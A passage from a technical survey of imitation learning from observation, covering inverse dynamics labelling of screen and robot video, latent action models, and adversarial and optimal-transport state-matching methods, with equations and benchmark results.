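where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\hat h$ is the learned inverse model and $h^*$ gives the true probabilities of the expert's actions for each pair of states. The policy is therefore at least as close to the expert as the inverse model is to the truth. Labelling beats cloning whenever $h^*$ is easier to learn than the expert's policy. Both averages run over the expert's own states, so the result says nothing about states the expert never visits.

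Morin and colleagues give two reasons why $h^*$ is often easier to learn than the policy. First, it can be simpler. In a maze, an expert that never walks into walls always moves one square in the direction it chose, so subtracting its position from the next one reveals the action. A linear model can learn this in a maze of any size, while the policy has to store the way out from every square. If the expert did walk into walls, the difference would be zero whichever direction it chose. Second, the inverse model can infer the action without information about where the expert was heading.

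The other reason is that $h^*$ is often less random. Morin and colleagues used an open grid where the expert travels from one corner to the opposite one by stepping right and down in any order. With few labels, clones did worse as the expert's choices became more random. Policies trained on inferred actions were affected much less, because the action could still be identified from each move.

On 16 simple video games, labelling did far better than cloning on the same labels in nine and made little or no difference in the rest. The gap was larger on average in games where the character moves only when the player acts than in games with momentum, gravity or moving platforms. The gap was also large in a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, where only 10 demonstrations, about 5% of those available, had true labels. In that task, the action is the pusher's next position, which the next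 frame shows. On Libero-10, two labelled demonstrations per task were enough for policies based on inverse models to do better than clones in most comparisons.

### Labelling screen recordings

Computer use suits the method because many actions leave a clear trace. If a "K" appears in a text box, the user almost certainly pressed that key. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) turns screen videos into training data by using a vision-language model to find each click, drag, scroll and stretch of typing and mark when it begins and ends. *D2E* (2025) extends labelling to many PC games, and its inverse model can infer actions in games it was not trained on. According to the model's description page (open-world-agents, *Generalist-IDM-1B*), it was trained on 267 hours of recorded play from 29 games.

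The largest project is FDM-1, a model that operates a computer from continuous screen video. Standard Intelligence reports in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* that it trained an inverse model on 40,000 hours of contractor-labelled recordings, then used it to label 11 million hours of video. That is about 275 hours of video for every hour labelled by contractors, compared with about 36 for Minecraft. The company gives no results for smaller labelled sets, so it is unclear whether it needed all 40,000 hours.

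Some actions, such as copying text, have little immediate effect on the screen. The evidence of a copy appears only when the user pastes, perhaps minutes later. Standard Intelligence therefore gives its inverse model minutes of video at a time. The model first fills in the actions it is most confident about, then uses them to help infer the rest. By contrast, p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes an open model that takes ten screenshots at five per second. Those two seconds are long enough to show a click or a scroll, but seldom both a copy and its paste.

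Standard Intelligence also compared policies trained on inferred actions with policies trained on the contractors' real ones. Policies trained on inferred actions did better at aiming the mouse and operating menus and buttons, presumably because there was much more video. These policies improved more slowly on typing and verbal tasks, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. A slightly wrong mouse path usually still ends on the button, but a wrong letter is a typing error. The company ran these tests itself, and the contractor data ran out early in the comparison.

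### Labelling robot video

For robots, the true labels usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records the commands. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) starts from videos of people, generates matching videos of a robot and infers the robot's actions from those. Seven of its eleven real-world tasks had only a human video, so the inverse model had no labelled demonstrations of them. The model's estimates of the wrist's position were less accurate than those from tracking the human hand, and the researchers corrected them using the geometry of the arm. *StableIDM* (2026) deals with videos in which the robot's arm is partly out of frame, so the movement that would identify the action is missing.

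Generated video removes the need to find suitable recordings, but an inverse model will assign actions even to a movement that no robot could make. *VeriTouch* (2026) screens generated video and touch data before inferring any actions, and describes two other systems with related safeguards. EVA trains its video generator to produce movements whose inferred actions are smooth and within the robot's speed and acceleration limits. TACO looks for moments in real runs when the robot nearly failed, generates short clips of how it could recover, and labels the clips with actions. These clips provide the recovery examples that ordinary demonstrations lack, as long as the generated recoveries would work on a real robot.

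A policy can also supply the missing labels. *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model* (He, Liu and Sanchez, 2026) adapted a large robot model with real actions for only 10% of the demonstrations. A copy of the model, the teacher, proposed actions for the rest. The teacher chooses actions as a policy would, without inferring them from the next frame, so it can be confidently wrong about what the demonstrator did. The method therefore keeps only proposals that fit the instruction, are feasible for the robot and agree with the change between frames. The adapted model succeeded on 89% of Libero trials, 8 percentage points more than a model trained only on the labelled demonstrations.

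## Learning action codes from unlabelled video

Unlike the inverse models described so far, which learn from true actions, a *latent action model* learns from video alone. It assigns a short code, called a *latent action*, to the change between two frames, without specifying which real action the code stands for.

### One transition, from frames to steering angle

Suppose a clip shows a car moving 10 centimetres to the left within its lane. An encoder $I$ receives the frame before the movement, $s$, and the frame after it, $s'$, and outputs a code $z = I(s, s')$. A decoder $F$ receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, write the training objective for the two networks as

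$$\min_{I,F}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')}\,\big\|s' - F(s, I(s,s'))\big\|^2.$$

The decoder can see the road, the trees and the colour of the car in the first frame. It needs the code only for what it cannot infer from that frame, here the movement to the left. If the code were as large as the picture, it could hold a copy of the second frame, so designers usually keep it small. Some use a fixed list of codes, called a codebook, and others use a few continuous numbers. A codebook with eight entries can convey at most three bits per transition, which is enough to distinguish left, right and straight ahead but far too little to encode a picture.

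The encoder cannot drive the car because it needs a future frame as input. In the usual second stage, the encoder assigns a code to every pair of frames in the video, and a policy $\pi(z \mid s)$ learns to predict each pair's code from the first frame alone. This is behaviour cloning with codes in place of actions.

The third stage needs a small set of transitions labelled with their true actions. The encoder assigns codes to these transitions, and an action decoder learns which action goes with which code. If code 5 occurs in 20 labelled transitions and the driver steered left in 19 of them, the action decoder gives "left" a probability of about 95% whenever the policy outputs code 5. On the road, the policy chooses a code based on the current frame, and the action decoder turns it into a steering angle.

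### From a platform game to robots

An early version had no encoder. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, assume a fixed number of codes and train a network $G$ to make one prediction for each. Imagine a character that moves one square to the right three times out of four and one square to the left otherwise. A network with a single prediction would settle on the average movement, +0.5, which never happens. Edwards and colleagues penalise only the prediction closest to what happened:

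$$\min_{z}\,\big\|(s' - s) - G(s,z)\big\|^2.$$

With two codes, the prediction for one can become +1 (right) and the prediction for the other −1 (left). The policy learns to weight the codes so that the weighted average of their predictions matches the average movement. Here the average movement is 0.5, so the policy gives the rightward code a weight of 0.75 and the leftward code 0.25, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

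The learner then tries actions in the environment. After each one, it finds the code whose predicted next state is closest to the state it reached, and stores the action as a label for that code. Edwards and colleagues compare this to watching a friend play a video game before picking up the joystick. The learner only has to match actions to codes, which takes less practice than learning how the whole environment responds. They report that the method matched the expert after a few steps of practice on three classic control tasks and the platform game CoinRun, and did better than behavioural cloning from observation.

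The method assumes a limited set of actions with predictable effects. Even then, codes and actions need not correspond one to one. For example, a character that walks into a wall stays where it is, and the model may give this outcome its own code.

Schmidt and Jiang's LAPO (2024) is one of the later systems that use an encoder. According to Ki and colleagues, LAPO clones the codes and then improves the policy through reinforcement learning in the environment. Ye and colleagues' LAPA (2025) brought the idea to large robot models. It assigns codebook entries to video, trains a vision-language model to predict them from an image and a written instruction, and then trains that model on a small number of robot demonstrations with true actions.

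The right action for a code can depend on the state. Edwards and colleagues give the example of an agent turned upside down, for which "move up" looks like "move down". Ki and colleagues tested giving the action decoder the state as well as the code on a simulated task with a cube. Including the state raised the success rate from 54% to 74% when every recording had true actions, but lowered it from 62% to 55% when only 5% had them, presumably because the decoder then had more to learn from few examples.

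### When the code records the wrong change

The training objective does not refer to the agent. A code that describes a pedestrian crossing the road or the camera shaking also helps the decoder predict the next frame. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) shows that the objective causes information about such outside changes to leak into the code when they are at least as large as the changes the agent causes. It describes outside changes of this size as typical of videos recorded in uncontrolled settings.

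A linear example shows why. Suppose steering changes the picture by an amount with variance 1, and a passing pedestrian independently changes other parts of it with variance 4. A code made of a single number leaves the decoder with an error of 4 if it records the steering and 1 if it records the pedestrian. Training minimises this error, so the code ends up recording the pedestrian.

A code with two numbers could record both the steering and the pedestrian's movement, and a few labelled examples would be enough to read the steering from it. But the policy would still have to predict the pedestrian's next step. Alternatively, the system could first convert frames into features in which the pedestrian's variance is only 0.25, so that even a single-number code would record the steering. The same paper identifies this visual representation as the main influence on how much outside change reaches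 the model.

*ConLA* (Dai, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested LAPA visually by applying codes from one clip to an unrelated picture. A code for "move left" should have moved things left in the new picture. But when the codes came from human video, the decoder produced images dominated by the content of the original clip.

Poor codes can make a robot perform worse than it would with no codes. In *FreshVLA*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested their robot policy on Libero-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting and other features of the Libero tasks. Without codes, the policy succeeded 58.9% of the time when the camera angle changed. With codes from an unguided encoder, success fell to 46.7%. Guiding the encoder towards parts of the image that change rapidly raised it to 60.0%. The researchers had already left out wrist cameras, stabilised the videos and removed clips with abrupt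 changes in background or lighting.

### Learning the codes from human video

Dai and colleagues use weak labels to train the encoder to pick out the changes that matter. Each of their 220,847 clips of people handling everyday objects is labelled with one of 174 action categories. They pull together the codes of clips in the same category and push apart those of clips in different categories. They also play each clip backwards, which reverses the movement but leaves the scene much the same, and compare the two versions to separate movement from scene.

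They pretrained robot models in several ways, then trained each model on the same 100 robot demonstrations and tested it on four simulated tasks, with 24 trials per task.

| Pretraining | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| Human video, actions inferred by an inverse model trained on labelled data | 45.8% |
| Human video, LAPA codes | 52.1% |
| Human video, ConLA codes | 64.6% |
| Robot demonstrations with true actions | 63.5% |

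Adding the category labels alone raised LAPA's result to 58.4%, and the reversed clips account for most of the remaining gain. Dai and colleagues' method surpassed pretraining on true robot actions by only one trial out of 96, although they emphasise this result. The comparison with LAPA is more informative. With ten times as much human video, LAPA's successes rose only from 48 to 50 out of 96 trials, while ConLA's rose from 56 to 62. More footage may help little if the codes mostly describe scenery.

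*GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) needs no category labels. Its encoder learned from 19,860 hours of human video, much of it filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint, where every turn of the head moves the whole picture. During training, a separate model that estimates three-dimensional movement provides extra targets for the code. To reduce the effect of camera movement, the researchers subtract the median movement across the image. If most of the image shifts 12 pixels to the left while a hand shifts only 5, the hand's remaining movement is 7 pixels to the right.

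They measured the quality of the codes with a *probe*, a simple model that predicts true robot actions from frozen codes. The extra targets reduced the probe's average squared error on four robot datasets from 0.46 to 0.29. On a real arm that had to place a bowl on a plate, a policy using the codes succeeded in 19 of 20 familiar trials, the same as Fast-WAM, a comparable policy. When the bowl or the background changed, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and Fast-WAM in 13. The size of this advantage is uncertain because each policy had only 20 trials.

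### Making codes usable with few robot labels

A code that describes a movement well may still be hard to turn into motor commands. *WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains each code for two uses while the robot policy is learning. The code is the only input to the part of the policy that outputs actions, and a decoder also uses it to predict coming changes in the scene. Recordings with true actions train both parts. Video without actions trains only the prediction of changes, but this still shapes the codes that the robot uses.

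On 24 simulated tabletop tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each, WALA succeeded 53.9% of the time when trained on a tenth of the demonstrations, compared with 18.1% for the same policy trained only on actions. The action-only policy needed all the demonstrations to reach 54.2%. Adding unlabelled video of the same tasks to the labelled tenth raised WALA's success rate by up to 13.9 percentage points.

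With all the demonstrations, WALA reached 75.2%. Much of this gain did not depend on codes learned beforehand, since a version without pretraining, which had to predict both upcoming changes and its actions, reached 67.8%.

On a real robot with 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, adding 400 human videos per task raised success from 63.3% to 74.2%. With 200 demonstrations and no human videos, success was 75.0%. Human videos also helped with tasks that had no robot demonstrations. The robot picked up and placed bread in 24 of 30 trials with 150 human videos of the task, and in 9 without them. Successes at placing two apples on a plate rose from 0 to 8. Liu and colleagues had trained the robot on other tasks with true actions, and they suggest that the videos helped it reuse known movements rather than learn new ones.

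### Forty-one design choices

*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) compares ways of building these systems. By Liang and colleagues' count, it covers 41 design choices about how the model forms its codes, which training objectives shape them, and how a robot policy uses them. The study tests three main ways for a policy to use the codes. They can serve only to train the vision-language part of the policy, which then produces actions directly. The policy can also predict a code first and translate it into an action, or predict codes and actions together.

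Results from the individual systems are hard to compare because, as *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) points out, earlier methods changed the codes and the rest of the robot model together. Liang and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their tests on Libero by varying the type of code within one system. The same policy without any codes averaged 96.0%.

| Type of code | Continuous | From a codebook |
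|---|---|---|
| One time scale | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Two time scales | 98.2% | 88.1% |

Only one of the four types of action code improved the average. It combines a slowly changing part, for progress through the task, with a faster-changing part, for details such as adjusting a grip. The codebook versions did worse than using no codes, perhaps because a short list of codes cannot express fine differences in movement.

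The choice of training target matters too. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, movement targets brought the average probe error down to 0.29, compared with 0.46 for predicting pixels and at best 0.49 for predicting image features.

### Improving on the demonstrators

Video archives contain clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones. Even the bad attempts are useful for learning action codes, because a failed grasp still shows how a hand and an object move. But cloning the codes afterwards also copies the failures. Ki and colleagues instead look for the recorded movements that led towards a given goal.

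Searching freely for the most promising code works poorly because a code may describe a movement that is possible in one state but not in another. In a check on simulated cube manipulation, a limited search found no physical realisation for 73% of codes transferred to a different state. Mixing two good codes can also fail. If one takes the arm round the left of an obstacle and the other takes it round the right, the code halfway between may lead the arm into the obstacle.

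LAPIS, a method from Ki and colleagues, avoids untested codes. It estimates how strongly each recorded movement leads towards the goal, keeps the better ones, and trains a policy that can represent several distinct options. Ki and colleagues prove that, with an ideal action decoder, an improvement measured in codes carries over to real actions if actions have fully predictable effects and the policy chooses only codes recorded in the current state. If, in addition, rewards depend only on the states reached, the best policy over codes is also the best over recorded actions. Otherwise one code can cover actions with different rewards, such as pushes of different force on a tile that does not move.

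LAPIS moved a single cube successfully in 62% of trials when 5% of the recordings were labelled with true actions, compared with 4% for cloning the codes. Cloning true actions with every recording labelled reached only 11%, so the gain came from selecting better behaviour. With 1% labelled, LAPIS still reached 50%, while no other method in that comparison exceeded 2%. LAPIS was less successful at navigation. It succeeded 49% of the time in a medium-sized maze, where another reinforcement learning method using the same codes reached 89%, and it never reached the goal in the largest maze.

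### Fewer labels, but the same kind of clone

A policy trained by behaviour cloning to predict action codes faces the same distribution shift as any other cloned policy. It can err by choosing the wrong code or by translating the right one into the wrong action. Training on large amounts of video may reduce the error at each step and cover more situations, but it does not change how errors compound once the robot is acting.

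*ReLAP* (Praveen, Rouzbayani and colleagues, 2026) addresses compounding errors, but within the model that predicts future frames. In ordinary training, the decoder starts each prediction from a real frame. ReLAP starts from one real frame and feeds each prediction back in for four steps, covering 1.6 seconds. An inaccurate early code therefore adds to the error at every later step, and training takes those later errors into account when correcting it. Frames are represented as image features, and each code consists of 16 numbers.

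The resulting robot policy succeeded in 97.9% of 2,000 Libero trials, close to the 98.1% and 98.2% of two rival methods that use a formula to enforce consistency between codes. Of its 42 failures, 24 were on Libero-10, the set of long tasks. When the camera angle changed, success fell to 20.5%. Praveen and colleagues report no robot test without the multi-step training, so its contribution is unclear. The robot does not use the frame predictor when it acts, and the four-step training does not include states produced by the policy's own mistakes.

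A more direct check uses results from Liang and colleagues, who tested their policy with and without codes on CALVIN, where a simulated robot must complete five subtasks in a row. Dividing each published success rate by the previous one gives the chance of completing the next subtask after completing all the earlier ones.

| Subtask | With codes | Without codes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.6% | 95.4% |
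| Second | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| Third | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Fourth | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| Fifth | 91.1% | 93.3% |

The policy with codes completed all five subtasks 77.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the policy without them, but its advantage came entirely from the first two subtasks. If codes helped the robot cope with the consequences of earlier errors, the advantage should last into the later subtasks. The comparison is imperfect, because a policy that fails less at the start reaches the later subtasks in more of the difficult sequences.

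On Libero-10, codes raised success from 93.0% to 98.0%, a larger gain than on the shorter tasks. Fewer errors at each stage would be enough to explain this. If a task has ten equally difficult stages, cutting the chance of failure at each from 0.7% to 0.2% raises overall success from about 93% to 98%, even if the policy gets no better at recovering from errors.

In LAPO's final stage, however, the policy is trained by reinforcement learning on the states it reaches itself. Edwards and colleagues' learner also acts in the environment, but only to learn which action belongs to which code.

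## Matching the expert's states by trial in the environment

Practice can teach a policy to recover from its own errors if it gets a training signal in the states those errors lead to. One way to produce this signal is to compare the states the learner visits with those the expert visited. In a driving task, for example, a program can compare the learner's positions in the lane with those in the expert's recording. It gives a low reward to positions near the verge, where the learner has been and the expert has not, and a high reward to positions near the middle. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Because it takes later rewards into account, it favours steering back from the verge even though the car is still out of place for a moment. The learner does not need the expert's steering angles, because it learns by trial which of its own actions bring the car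 back.

### Measuring the distance between two state distributions

To make this comparison precise, choose a set $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. The *integral probability metric* is the largest difference in average value that any of them shows between the learner's state distribution and the expert's:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\pi, \pi^*) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{s} f(s)\,\big(d_\pi(s) - d_{\pi^*}(s)\big).$$

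One test function might be 1 outside the lane and 0 inside it. If the learner is outside on 3% of steps and the expert on 1%, its averages for the two differ by 0.02. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) lists three distances for different choices of $\mathcal{F}$. All functions with values between −1 and 1 give the total variation distance, all functions whose slope is at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance, and a set of smooth functions built from a measure of similarity between states gives the maximum mean discrepancy.

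Now suppose that the true cost of a step depends only on the state, so that it is some function $c(s)$. The state distribution is an average over the $H$ steps of the task, which means that the total expected cost $J(\pi)$ is $H$ times the average of $c$ under $d_\pi$. If $c$ is one of the test functions, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = H\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[c(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[c(s)]\Big) \le H\, d_{\mathcal{F}}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

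A metric of 0.01 over 100 steps therefore allows a loss of at most 1. The bound holds even if $c$ is unknown, as long as $\mathcal{F}$ contains it. It does not cover costs that depend on the action itself, such as the fuel a driver uses to follow a given path.

Under Ross and Bagnell's bound, a cloning error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps would allow a loss of 100. That error rate covers only the expert's states, while the metric also covers the learner's. The earlier clone that could not get back on course lost 368 over 1,000 steps, so its metric is at least 0.368 if a test function marks off-course states. Because drift raises the metric, a learner has to reduce drift to reduce the metric. Keeping the metric small may well become harder as the task gets longer.

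### Why single states may not be enough

A robot that walks round a clock face, one hour mark per step, spends a twelfth of its time at each mark whichever way it goes. If the expert walks clockwise and the learner anticlockwise, every test function has the same average for both, so the metric is zero. Pairs of successive states distinguish the two, because only the expert goes from 3 to 4. Including the robot's velocity in the state would also work. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, give cyclic tasks like this as a reason to match pairs. The linear bound also holds for costs of the form $c(s, s')$ if the test functions take pairs too.

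Matching pairs of consecutive states assumes that the learner can make the same transitions as the expert. A slow van cannot reproduce a fast hatchback's pairs, even if it follows the same path. Burnwal and colleagues report that some methods for such cases match single states instead, although this does not in general ensure similar behaviour. Others identify the expert transitions that the learner can make and match only those.

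### GAIfO

Torabi and colleagues' method, generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), first appeared in 2018. It adapts GAIL, which compares state-action pairs, to pairs of successive states. A network called the *discriminator* receives a pair and outputs a number $D(s, s')$ between 0 and 1, close to 1 if the pair probably came from the learner and close to 0 if it probably came from the expert. The policy and the discriminator train against each other:

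$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,s')\big)\big].$$

In each round, the learner runs its current policy and records the transitions. The discriminator then takes a training step to separate these from the expert's transitions, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with $-\log D(s,s')$ as the reward.

The best possible discriminator outputs the learner's share of each transition. If a transition makes up 8% of the learner's steps and 2% of the expert's, $D$ is 0.8 and the reward is 0.22. With the percentages reversed, $D$ is 0.2 and the reward is 1.61, so the policy learns to make that transition more often. Once the two distributions match, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every transition, so the final reward can't be used to train another learner later.

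With an ideal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of pairs. This divergence limits the loss even though it is not an integral probability metric. For a cost between 0 and 1, the difference in average cost is at most the square root of twice the divergence, so guaranteeing a difference of no more than 0.01 requires a divergence of at most 0.00005.

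In Torabi and colleagues' original tests on simulated control tasks, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, which also had the expert's actions. On most tasks it did much better than a method that rewarded the learner for being close to the expert's state at the same moment. That reward suits tasks with a fixed timetable, but in hopping or balancing, a learner that lags behind the expert loses reward at every step even if it moves perfectly. Behavioural cloning from observation matched the expert at balancing a double pendulum but did badly at hopping and walking, perhaps because its early errors compounded.

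When the demonstrations were videos, GAIfO did not reach the expert's level, but it matched an agent that learned from images with the true reward. The obstacle was therefore probably the images rather than the missing reward. In *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues (2018) showed that the ideal discriminator gives the same output for frames as for the underlying states if different states always look different. This condition fails when an object hides the robot, or when the robot moves towards the camera in a way that leaves its image unchanged.

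The discriminator compared successive video frames, while the policy received joint angles and velocities. On Walker2d, the policy scored 2,506 with one expert video and 5,606 with 25. GAIL, which had the expert's states and actions, scored 5,674 and 5,597 respectively. A policy rewarded for matching the expert's pixels at each moment scored only 495 with 25 videos.

### When the order of states matters

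A state distribution averaged over the whole task does not record when each state occurs. Suppose a car has 100 steps and is scored on whether it ends in a parking bay. The expert waits at the entrance for 50 steps and then spends 50 in the bay. A learner that drives in after one step, stays for 50 and then returns to the entrance has exactly the same state distribution and shares 98 of its 99 pairs of consecutive states with the expert, but it fails the task. The linear bound does not apply here because the cost depends on the time as well as the state.

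Sun and colleagues' algorithm, FAIL (forward adversarial imitation learning), avoids this problem by matching the expert's states separately at each time step. It learns a different policy for each step, in order. To learn the policy for step $h$, it repeatedly runs the policies it has already learned, takes a random action at step $h$ and records the next state. It then looks for the test function that best separates these states from the expert's states at step $h+1$, and adjusts the new policy to reduce the difference. It alternates between updating the test function and the policy until the match is good, then fixes the policy and moves to the next time step.

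Because the recorded actions were chosen at random, FAIL can evaluate many candidate policies on the same records. With $K$ possible actions, it weights each record by $K$ times the probability that the candidate would take the recorded action. For example, if there are five possible actions and the candidate would take the recorded one 60% of the time, the record gets a weight of three.

Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee for tasks with a finite set of actions and a cost of at most 1 that depends only on the final state. The candidate policies $\Pi$ must include the expert's policy at each step. The test functions must include the expert's value function, which gives the expected cost from each state if the expert carried on from there. With high probability, FAIL's loss is then at most

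$$H^2\epsilon + H^2\epsilon_{\text{be}},$$

and, apart from constants and minor logarithmic terms, it needs

$$\frac{HK}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

practice runs, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The error $\epsilon_{\text{be}}$ depends on how well the test functions suit the task.

The number of states does not appear in this formula, so the guarantee can apply when the states are images. But it can require a huge number of runs. With 100 steps, five actions and $\epsilon_{\text{be}} = 0$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires $\epsilon = 0.00001$, which means about 5 trillion runs before multiplying by the logarithm. Real tasks may need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

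Even so, watching the expert can greatly reduce exploration. Sun and colleagues construct tasks shaped like a branching tree, with two actions at each fork, where only one path leads to a good outcome. With $H$ forks, the number of runs reinforcement learning needs grows as $2^H$, reaching about a million for 20 forks. A learner that has seen the expert's states once can try both actions at each fork and keep the one that leads to the expert's next state, so the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to $H$.

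Sun and colleagues compared FAIL with a version of GAIL that saw only single states, giving each a million training samples. FAIL did clearly better on two arm-reaching tasks that rewarded only arrival at the target. On a 100-step swimming task with rewards throughout, GAIL did better in some configurations. FAIL trains a separate policy for each step, using only data from that step, so longer tasks need more samples.

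### Discriminators that are too weak or too strong

A set of test functions that is too small misses important differences. If every function depends only on the car's speed, the metric is zero for a learner that drives along the pavement at the expert's speed. In FAIL, each policy starts from states that the earlier policies reached. So for every test function on the next state, the set should also contain the function that gives its expected value one step earlier under the expert's policy. Otherwise, two distributions may look alike at one step but differ at the next. The term $\epsilon_{\text{be}}$ measures how far the set falls short of this requirement.

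Very large sets cause the opposite problem. Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function with values between −1 and 1, and the states are camera images. Two recordings of the same driver on the same road will almost never share an image. A function that outputs 1 for every image in one recording and −1 for every image in the other separates them perfectly, so the estimated distance is at its maximum even though the driver is the same. The learner cannot use this estimate to distinguish a good policy from a bad one until it has roughly as many samples as there are possible images.

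Limiting how fast the test functions can change avoids this, because similar images must then get similar values. Sun and colleagues show that such functions also make $\epsilon_{\text{be}}$ zero if the system's dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth enough, but the number of practice runs needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space. If an expert is available during training, she can take over for one step from a state the learner has reached, and the learner records the resulting state. This also removes $\epsilon_{\text{be}}$ and reduces the bound on the loss to $H\epsilon$.

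Even a well-chosen reward can fail to teach the early part of a task. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a pen in a box. If most of the reward comes from late in the task, the robot can collect some of it by moving to the box without picking up the pen. One remedy is to give later rewards little weight at first and more as the robot learns each stage.

### Reusing old data instead of practising

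A robot may have logs of its earlier activity but no opportunity to practise the new task. The logs contain its states and actions, so they show what its actions do, while the state-only demonstrations show which states it should reach. Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues combine the two in a method called DILO, described in *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets*.

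DILO starts by treating the distribution of visits, rather than the policy, as the unknown. Not every distribution is possible. A policy can leave a state only as often as it arrives or starts there, and the environment determines where each action leads. The problem is to find the distribution closest to the expert's that satisfies these conditions. In optimisation theory, such a problem has a *dual*, which replaces each condition with an adjustable number. Here these numbers form a function $V(s,s')$, which measures how much moving from $s$ to $s'$ helps the learner stay close to the expert's distribution in the long run. The dual objective depends on the data through

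$$\gamma V(s', s'') - V(s, s'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Computing this takes three successive states and no actions, so it works on the expert's recordings as well as the learner's logs.

After learning $V$, DILO clones the learner's own logs, weighting each logged action by $e^{\tau V(s,s')}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours useful moves. Suppose the car was near the verge twice in the logs, and steered back once and carried on once. If $V$ is 2 for the first move and 0 for the second and $\tau = 1$, the weights are 7.4 and 1, and the policy steers back with a probability of 88%. The policy can therefore learn to recover from a poor driver's logs, provided they contain some recoveries. However, because the weight depends on the outcome, an action that helped only because of a gust of wind also gets a high weight.

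Unlike DILO, other offline methods first train a discriminator and use its output as the reward. Sikchi and colleagues argue that the discriminator easily overfits a small set of demonstrations and that its errors accumulate as the learner adds up rewards. DILO's own training pushes $V(s,s')$ and $V(s',s'')$ in conflicting directions when the network represents neighbouring states similarly. Sikchi and colleagues correct for this by changing how the two gradients combine.

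The table shows scores for four simulated robots with one state-only demonstration, on a scale where experts score around 100. ORIL and SMODICE are earlier offline methods.

| Robot | ORIL | SMODICE | DILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 75.2 | 100.5 | 97.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 60.5 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| Walker2d | 27.0 | 108.4 | 108.4 |
| Ant | 54.2 | 122.6 | 122.2 |

DILO is clearly ahead of SMODICE only on HalfCheetah. The logs also made the problem easier than it sounds, because they mixed a million transitions from random behaviour with 200 expert runs and included the actions, though the expert runs were not labelled. The main task was therefore to find the good behaviour in the logs. If the logs contain no useful actions in some state, no weighting can supply them, and the robot cannot try new ones in the environment. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes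 another option for logs of mixed quality, which assigns rewards according to how close the logged states are to the expert's.

### Unstable training and the distance to the expert

GAIfO trains the policy on a reward that changes whenever the discriminator does. Each update also needs new transitions from the current policy and does not reuse earlier ones. Burnwal and colleagues describe discriminators as often unstable and sensitive to their settings. Two improvements they list are OPOLO, which reuses old transitions, and DIFO, which uses a diffusion model as the discriminator. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) also criticises adversarial training as unstable and replaces it with a generative model that scores how typical a movement is of the expert.

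Another problem arises when the learner and expert have no states in common, as often happens early in training. A perfect discriminator then gives every learner state the same output. If the expert always drives exactly in the middle of the road and the learner always drives a fixed distance to the right, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum whether that distance is one metre or ten. The Wasserstein distance is 1 metre in the first case and 10 metres in the second, so it gives the learner a signal that it is getting closer.

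The Wasserstein distance is a form of *optimal transport*, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. Suppose the learner is 0 and 40 centimetres from the centre line at two moments, and the expert is 10 and 30. A learner state can be paired with an expert state from a different moment. Pairing 0 with 10 and 40 with 30 gives an average gap of 10 centimetres, while the other pairing gives 30. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, and each learner state gets a reward equal to minus its share of that distance.

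Straight-line distance can still be misleading because, in a maze, a learner just across a wall from the expert's position may have a long way to go. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, therefore learn coordinates in which states are close if one is easy to reach from the other. Their method, LWAIL, learns these coordinates from 10,000 pairs of successive states recorded during random behaviour, then trains a discriminator on states expressed in these coordinates.

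In a medium-sized maze, the method scored 145 with the learned coordinates and 118 without them. When the researchers shifted the starting state slightly at random, so that the learner began where the expert had never been, the method scored 143 with the coordinates and −17 without them. The coordinates evidently helped the learner find its way back from unfamiliar states. Yang and colleagues' theory assumes that actions have nearly predictable effects, and strong random disturbances to the actions roughly halved the method's average score on four simulated robots.

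### Recent comparisons

Yang and colleagues also compared state-only methods on those four robots, with a single demonstration and a million practice steps for each method.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCO | 21.3 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 25.3 | 12.9 |
| GAIfO | 58.7 | 29.8 | 52.7 | 13.0 | 38.6 |
| OPOLO | 99.2 | 59.0 | 37.1 | 129.5 | 81.2 |
| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
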